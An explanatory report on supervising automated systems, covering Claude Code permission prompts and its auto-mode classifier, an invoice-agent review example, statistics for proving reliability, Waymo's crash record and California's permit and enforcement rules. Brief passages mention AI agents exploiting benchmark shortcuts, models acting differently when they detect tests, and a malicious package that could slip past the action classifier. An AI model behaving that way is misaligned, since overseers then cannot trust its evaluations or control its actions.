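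Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These questions resemble a car's transition demand, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Approval prompts are weaker supervision than they appear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. A better test of supervision is whether users refuse clearly dangerous requests.

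In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt partway through a coding session with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Software engineers call this decline *approval fatigue*. According to Osmani, it happens because every approval feels the same, whatever the user is approving.

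The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. The decline during the session is harder to explain this way, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

### Replacing prompts with an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

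The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the same test, or 89 per cent. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asks for more independent evidence on deliberate attacks. His example is a software package with ordinary-looking instructions for running its tests, one of which downloads a second package that steals the user's data. A classifier probably could not recognise the theft from the command alone.

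An outside test of an earlier version gave much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81 per cent. The researchers used server-maintenance tasks and varied how precise the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The product has since changed and the tests differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the 89 per cent applies to obviously dangerous commands and may not hold for an ordinary clean-up job that deletes slightly too much. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

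### Reviewing the invoice agent's payments

The clerk who works with the invoice agent has so far reviewed only the exceptions. Suppose the company now wants the clerk to approve each of the 2,000 monthly payments, and 1 per cent, or 20, are wrong. A clerk who catches 70 per cent of the errors lets 6 through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 14 through. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the clerk never rejects a correct payment.

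At two minutes per payment, the work takes about 67 hours a month, and the clerk sees roughly one wrong payment a day. The company would struggle to tell a good reviewer from a bad one by their approval rates, because the first clerk approves 99.3 per cent of payments and the second 99.7 per cent. To find out which kind it has, the company would have to insert known errors and count how many the clerk catches, as Anthropic did with its testers.

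Two changes could help:

| Arrangement | Wrong payments | Caught | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews everything and catches 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Clerk reviews everything and catches 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Program flags 100 payments, and the clerk reviews only those | 20 | About 14 | About 6 |
| Better agent, with a clerk who catches 30% | 2 | 0.6 on average | 1.4 on average |

The third row assumes that the 100 flagged payments include 16 of the 20 errors and that the clerk catches 90 per cent of those. A high rate is reasonable because about one flagged payment in six is wrong, and the clerk has time to examine each of them. This catches about as many errors as careful review of every payment, but the clerk reads only a twentieth as many payments. But the four errors that the program does not flag go out unreviewed, and a fraudster who learned its rules would try to keep payments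 from being flagged.

The agent in the last row makes a tenth as many mistakes. Its supervisor may well become complacent, but far fewer wrong payments go out than with the original agent and an attentive clerk. Complacency is therefore not in itself an argument against better automation. It matters most when the company removes other protections because it is relying on the clerk, or when the remaining errors are the expensive ones.

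### Why supervising an agent differs from driving

The invoice agent can leave a held payment in a queue until the clerk has read the contract and phoned the supplier, whereas a car has to keep driving during the ten seconds of a transition demand. Most of the research on takeover times is therefore irrelevant to the clerk, but the research on complacency still applies.

Many of an agent's actions can also be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did afterwards. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are easier to reverse than in payments.

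The number of prompts makes the reviewer's job harder. A developer may see hundreds a day and can easily turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Asking for fewer and larger decisions may work better. The same users approved 97 per cent of individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste, but they show that people will object when they have something substantial to judge.

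An agent's errors are also harder to see than a car's. A driver who looks up can tell that the car is leaving its lane, but a clerk checking an agent's work could study a well-forged invoice for ten minutes and find nothing wrong. More time helps only if the clerk can check something the forger does not control, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

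## How much evidence a further step needs

Before a taxi company removes the safety driver, or an accounts department stops checking an agent's payments, it needs to know how often the system fails when nobody steps in. The simplest evidence is a long run of trials without a failure.

### How long a clean record has to be

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of completing n trials in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails one time in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of ten clean trials, so ten clean trials are weak evidence of reliability. Its chance of 29 clean trials is below 5 per cent.

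To show with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have a chance of only 1 − C of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the system is good enough.

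*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

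Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take even more driving. Researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

At the time, Google had 55 cars and 1.3 million automated miles. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers 275 million in about 16 months. But it can drive that much only because it already carries the public, so the evidence about deaths arrives after the decision it was supposed to inform.

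### Waymo's crash record

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can study them with far fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They divided crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. The largest reduction was in injury-causing crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent).

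Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and how many Waymo had, whoever was at fault. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo (actual) | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
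|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

The figure for serious injuries is the most impressive but also the least certain, because it rests on three crashes. Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of having none. Atlanta's reductions in all injuries and in airbag deployments were statistically significant, because those crashes are more common.

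The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers used police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing the fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

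Waymo's researchers raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The researchers could not match human and Waymo driving by time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

### Independent checks and disputes

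The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes. They read accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or possibly for about 22 per cent. Of these, 64 occurred in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

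The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts its taxis serve. Waymo's approach seems fairer to a taxi service, but it also makes the estimated reduction larger. Even on the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

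Teoh and colleagues caution that their judgements about which crashes people would report were subjective, and that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. They also note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a rate below that average doesn't make a fleet "safe". They found that Waymo cars had a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 per cent lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset has 86 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

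Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much.

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey said that the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

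The dispute over deaths has been more heated. In January 2026, David Zipper argued in Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knew the answer. *The Argument* replied that he had counted human and Waymo deaths differently. For human drivers he used deaths per mile, which counts a two-car crash with one death once. For Waymo he counted each car's involvement in a fatal crash, so the same crash would count twice if both cars were Waymos. A Waymo had been present at two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding car hit a queue of cars at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him.

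Philip Koopman divides each death by the number of vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo about 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles. Human drivers average one death in roughly 80 million miles. But one more fatal crash could change that comparison completely, and Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles to settle the question. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles for a statistical result on deaths alone.

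The Argument is right that the injury data are strong and that deaths are still too rare to be a good test. It is reasonable to expect that a fleet with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes will kill fewer people, but this is still an inference, and a weaker one for freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and Waymo's published comparison has no data.

Other critics want a tougher benchmark. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the figure rested on three Waymo crashes against 16 in New York. The researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls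 Waymo's record "encouraging" but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo answers that no public data give both crashes and mileage for such drivers.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises better evidence on newer cars, from a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance. These reductions were only two percentage points smaller than those against all cars, so old vehicles are not the reason for Waymo's advantage.

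### Safety cases

When a company has too few miles, it can combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. The main American standard for automated vehicles is UL 4600, first published by the standards organisation UL in 2020 and written principally by Koopman. It requires the developer to state its safety claims, explain why they follow from the evidence, and consider a long list of hazards. An independent assessor then examines the argument. The standard does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

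One claim in a safety case might be that the car will stop safely if its main computer fails. Such a failure may happen only once in many millions of miles on the road, but engineers can switch the computer off hundreds of times in a week on a test track and check that the spare takes over. The safety case makes these tests useful by showing which failures they do and don't cover. UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking whether their claims hold once the vehicles are in service. If a claim depends on sensors missing a pedestrian less than once in a given number of encounters, the company has to count the misses.

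Waymo has long faced the shortage of data on severe crashes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes setting separate human benchmarks for different severities and operating domains. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about human mistakes, but human crash records contain no examples of mistakes that only software would make.

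A company writing its own safety case also has a strong interest in the conclusion. Britain's official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. UL 4600's independent assessment partly addresses this problem. Some regulators also require a safety case before they issue a permit, which gives them a reason to look for gaps.

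### Fifteen months of faultless payments

The same formula applies to the invoice agent. Suppose the company will stop checking individual payments once it can show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. At 2,000 payments a month, the requirements are:

| Error rate to rule out | Faultless payments needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 3 working days |
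| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 12.5 years |

One wrong payment would extend the test from 15 months to almost 24. The company also has to know that the payments were right. If its auditors find only 70 per cent of errors, it needs about 42,800 payments in which they find no error, which takes 21 months.

The supplier of an agent's underlying AI model may well replace it before the agent has enough of a record to justify a further step. Whether the old record still counts depends on how much the new model differs, which nobody at the company deploying the agent is likely to know. Waymo has a similar problem. It pools miles from several generations of software because smaller samples would make the results less certain, and it relies on its safety case to judge each new release. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's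 development process works, but weaker evidence about its current software.

A company with an invoice agent can test a new model more easily than a carmaker can test a new driving system. It can run the model overnight on the last 15 months of invoices, without sending any money, and compare the model's decisions with the correct ones. This catches most ordinary mistakes quickly, but it is less effective for anything the old invoices don't contain, such as a new kind of fraud.

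The company could also write a small safety case. It could claim that the agent picks the wrong account less than once in 1,000 payments, and that the payment service fails to block a wrong account less than once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, money goes to a wrong account less than once in 100,000 payments. The company could test the first claim with 2,995 payments and the second with 299 deliberately wrong ones, instead of waiting 12.5 years. Since each claim has only 95 per cent confidence, the confidence in both together may be as low as 90 per cent. The assumption of independence is a greater worry, because if a fraudster gets a false account number into the company's supplier records, the agent and the payment service will both accept it.

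### What agent benchmarks measure

Most agent benchmarks give an average score on a set of tasks, which doesn't show that serious failures are rare. Lassiter and Bent describe one, the Tool Dexterity Index, which awards 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and subtracts half a point for ignoring a better tool. An agent can therefore offset a misuse in its score with good work elsewhere, even if the misuse left a supplier unpaid.

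METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the curve predicts it will complete half the time. In its original study, from March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes.

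Agents have improved greatly since then, but the gap between the two horizons shows how much the required success rate matters. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 40 seconds at 99 per cent and less than half a second at 99.99 per cent. Nobody can do any task on the list in less than half a second, so a curve fitted to ordinary successes and failures can't reliably predict very rare failures. The study used 170 tasks, and even a perfect score on all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 1.7 per cent.

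In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, described the difficulty of making a system more reliable as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has the first nine, and in his experience each further nine (99 per cent, then 99.9) takes roughly the same amount of work. He rode in an impressive self-driving prototype around 2014, but the industry still needed many years to turn such demonstrations into products. The constant effort per nine is an engineer's impression and may not hold for agents. But the evidence needed to prove each nine rises tenfold by arithmetic, as the invoice table shows.

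Reliability at each step matters more in longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. These completion rates are too low for agents that notice and correct their mistakes. Good coding agents often do so when a test fails, but an agent that has just paid the wrong supplier gets no such signal.

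### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but software failures tend to cluster. If the invoice agent misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably do so every month. For this kind of error, 30,000 payments to 150 suppliers are closer to 150 trials than to 30,000, and a clean record shows only that fewer than about 2 per cent of layouts cause errors. Waymo's cars also share software, so one bad update could affect the whole fleet at once.

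Conditions also have to stay the same for earlier evidence to apply. Waymo has driven most of its miles in places with little snow, and The New Republic reports that the company suspended its San Antonio service after a car was swept onto a flooded road. A company that moves its invoice agent to a foreign subsidiary, with different tax rules and currencies, likewise needs new evidence.

Fraud is a more serious problem for the calculation, because a fraudster chooses what to send the agent. Suppose that 10 of the 30,000 invoices were forged and the agent caught them all. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is consistent with an agent that would accept a quarter of all forgeries. Once a fraudster finds a forgery that works, they will send more like it. To test the agent against fraud, the company would have to hire people to attack it, and would still learn only about the attacks those people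 thought of.

A test also has to resemble real use. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. That crash rate reflects the car and its safety driver together, so it can't establish how often the car would crash without the driver. Counts of how often safety drivers took over might fill the gap, but companies can distort them.

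Unlike cars, some AI agents exploit shortcuts that raise their benchmark scores without doing the task as intended, and Lassiter and Bent noted that existing evaluations seldom detect this. A language model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently, much as the Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents attacked real systems that they mistook for simulated ones. Frontier labs face this problem when they test for dangerous capabilities before a release. The company with the invoice agent can reduce it by putting realistic fake invoices in the live mailbox, setting the payment service to block them, and continuing these tests after the clerk stops checking every payment.

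## How driverless cars were permitted in stages and stopped

California requires a company's test cars to cover 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they can run without one. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so completing it without one proves very little about the cars' safety. The mileage works more like an entry requirement, and the public's main protections are the demand for more evidence at each stage and the agency's power to shrink or stop the operation afterwards.

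A 2012 law required the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for automated cars. The first rules, in 2014, covered only tests with a driver in the vehicle. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) reported that 23 manufacturers were running such tests. Rules for driverless testing and public use took effect on 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Waymo received the first driverless testing permit that October. The permit covered a marked area, by day and night, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

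In September 2021 the California DMV issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo, which let both companies charge for their services (California DMV, 2021). Cruise could operate without a driver, but only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Waymo could drive at any hour and at up to 65 mph, but had to keep a safety driver. Each permit allowed something the other ruled out, so neither was simply a step above the other.

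### From a safety driver to paying passengers

The current testing rules are in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of its regulations, and the deployment rules are in a second *Order to Adopt*, for Article 3.8. A driverless taxi company needs three approvals from the DMV and must then apply to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport.

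| Stage | What the company submits | Who decides | Data the agency receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Safety case, list of cars and drivers, training programme, proof that it can pay $5 million in damages | DMV | Crashes, miles, hard braking, system failures that made the driver take over |
| Driverless testing | Results from 50,000 miles with a driver, operational design domain, plan for emergency services | DMV | Crashes, miles, hard braking, cars stuck in traffic lanes |
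| Deployment | Results from 50,000 driverless miles, safety case | DMV | With the application, the past year's crashes, hard braking and stuck cars |
| Passenger service | Active DMV deployment permit, passenger safety plan | CPUC | Regular reports on trips |

Before any public testing, the company must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain as closely as practicable. Its test drivers need a nearly clean driving record, with no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years, and training in recovering from dangerous situations. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the safety case. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company may not charge them.

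To test without a driver, the company must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5. It must also describe how the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if it cannot reach one. Staff must monitor the car's communication link continuously. The company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles, but it does not need their consent.

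For deployment, the company must meet the stricter requirement of certifying that its vehicles are designed to be *incapable* of driving themselves outside the stated domain. California thus makes the domain a limit that the vehicle itself has to enforce, much as the payment service enforces the invoice agent's £5,000 ceiling. Under J3016, a domain only describes what a feature is for.

The maker of a Level 3 car can skip driverless testing and apply for deployment based on miles driven with a test driver, because the car needs a person in the driver's seat anyway.

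The CPUC's approval is separate because a vehicle that drives well can still provide a poor taxi service, for example if a passenger falls ill and nobody answers the help button. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* on Waymo's application explains that a company cannot offer driverless passenger service without an active deployment permit from the DMV. A company can, however, have the DMV's permission without the CPUC's. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, but CBS News reported that the company still needed the CPUC's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego.

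A permit also covers only what the company applied for. Suppose a company tests driverless cars on city streets at up to 45 mph and wants to try a freeway at 65 mph. The new type of road and the speed increase of more than 15 mph each require a new application, and the company must have driven at least 25,000 miles with a safety driver throughout the new domain. New districts, new hours, a different vehicle model and the removal of a weather restriction also require a new application, as does a change of SAE level, which is one of the seven changes listed.

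### What changed in 2026

Most of these details date from 28 April 2026, when the California DMV adopted a complete revision of its rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department had published the first draft for comment a year earlier and then revised it twice. Companies now have to present a safety case at every stage, including testing with a driver.

The reporting rules changed most. California used to collect annual counts of disengagements, or switches from automated to human driving during tests, but now requires monthly reports of more specific events. A hard-braking event, for instance, occurs when a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more slows at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph). Two companies measuring the same event should get the same result, but their counts may still be hard to compare because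 braking sharply for a child and for a plastic bag both count. Companies therefore have to report what the system identified as the reason for braking.

A car's stop counts as an "immobilization" if it happens in a live lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve the car. The company reports how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or was on railway tracks, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. Information about other stuck cars nearby would have been useful in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

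Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car runs a red light, for example. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous. The section of the law that creates the notice sets no fine, so the notice's effect depends on how the DMV uses the information.

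California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes two new duties for companies during emergencies. They must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If local officials declare an area closed, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Cities still cannot refuse a permit, but their emergency officials can now keep the cars off a particular street during a fire.

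The DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it, by limiting the fleet's size, hours or domain, or by requiring a person in the car again. It normally gives 15 days' notice before a suspension or revocation. But it acts at once if it finds an *imminent hazard*, which the rules define as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is finished. The company can demand a hearing, and it can get a restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. The burden of proof is then on the company, as it was when it first applied.

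### Heavy trucks and the Teamsters

The old rules barred driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which excluded nearly all road freight. The new rules lift that ban but require ten times the mileage. A truck developer must complete 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy. It may complete up to 400,000 miles of each stage in other states if it gives California the same reports on those miles.

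Trucks must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They can use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. The DMV excluded household removals, oversize loads and liquids in bulk tankers from the permitted uses. Some provisions applied immediately and others follow in stages, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

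Requiring more miles for trucks makes sense because a loaded truck does far more damage in a crash. But 500,000 is still a round number, and it is too few miles to estimate a death rate.

Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, is suing to challenge the truck rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. The union had backed bills to require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. It objects to the rules over both safety and jobs, and the DMV's process is designed to address only safety. Developers can collect data about hard braking, but no amount of testing can settle whether California should replace its truck drivers.

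### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco, and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic, as Cruise had programmed it to do in that case, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

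The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. That is sensible after a minor side impact but dangerous with a person under the car, and the system could not distinguish the two situations. Cruise had met the requirement to have a fallback, but the fallback's safety depended on the same perception system that had just failed.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the staff had shown video only up to the first stop. It said it learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm investigating for Cruise reported that employees had tried to play the full video in their meetings with regulators but had internet trouble. They had also not mentioned the dragging, the firm said. It found poor judgement and an adversarial attitude, but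 no clear evidence that the people involved had meant to deceive regulators.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's passenger permit. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, so the DMV had in effect returned it to the first stage. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States.

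In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

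The suspension clearly did far more damage than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million, but it is harder to establish how much of Cruise's collapse it caused. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, and Cruise was losing large sums before the crash. A company that was cheaper to run and more candid with its regulator might have recovered.

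The case also showed that the power to revoke a permit depends heavily on the duty to report. The DMV let Cruise's cars keep running for three weeks, and for eleven of those days it did not have the full video. California now requires a separate recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. But the dragging happened after the collision, so this rule alone would not guarantee footage of it. The DMV's general power to demand further information is more useful here, and a company that fails to respond now risks losing its permit for that alone.

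### Waymo's freeway ban

In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, including on 18 May, and the company paused freeway rides that month. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a federal recall filing in June described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway service in late July after it said it had updated the software.

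On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of the car.

On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing so that its driverless cars could not use any freeway in California. Its statement, quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), describes an "imminent hazard" from repeated incursions into places where people and equipment were at work. The incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective action after the May incursions.

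Waymo responded by suspending commercial freeway rides in every market, although the DMV has no authority outside California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said that the Route 101 incident had caused no collision or injury and that it was working with the DMV to resume the rides. Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

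The ban still appears to be in force. Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, described freeway operations as paused on 20 November, and by early December there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the restriction. The DMV has set no date for lifting it. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain.

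The DMV's decision to punish Waymo can be defended even though nobody was hurt in the incidents. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its published comparison leaves out freeways, so it is weak evidence about the roads in question. Crash rates also don't measure hazards that haven't yet caused a crash. More than a dozen incursions is a pattern, and a road worker behind a row of cones has very little protection from a car at 65 mph. Somebody might have died before the crash data were good enough to settle the argument.

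Waymo has a better argument about proportion. Passengers who would have taken a freeway now go by surface streets or in cars driven by people, and either could be more dangerous per trip. The DMV's definition of an imminent hazard does not require the agency to compare the risk a ban removes with the risk it creates. This probably matters little for a short ban, but a ban of a year or two would need a better justification.

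The restriction was narrow compared with Cruise's suspension. Waymo lost access to one type of road but kept the rest of its business, which gives it both the income and a reason to fix the problem. If an agency can only revoke a whole permit, it may hesitate to act against a company carrying half a million passengers a week. Withdrawing permission for a single driving condition, such as one type of road, is much easier.

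### Three other ways to decide

California is unusual in requiring a new permit at each stage of testing and use. American federal law, British law and the United Nations' new rules have some of the same elements but arrange them differently.

| System | Before public use | Afterwards | How the authority intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports | Investigation and recall |
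| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorises the vehicle against a legal test | Monitoring of vehicles in use | Changes, suspends or withdraws the authorisation |
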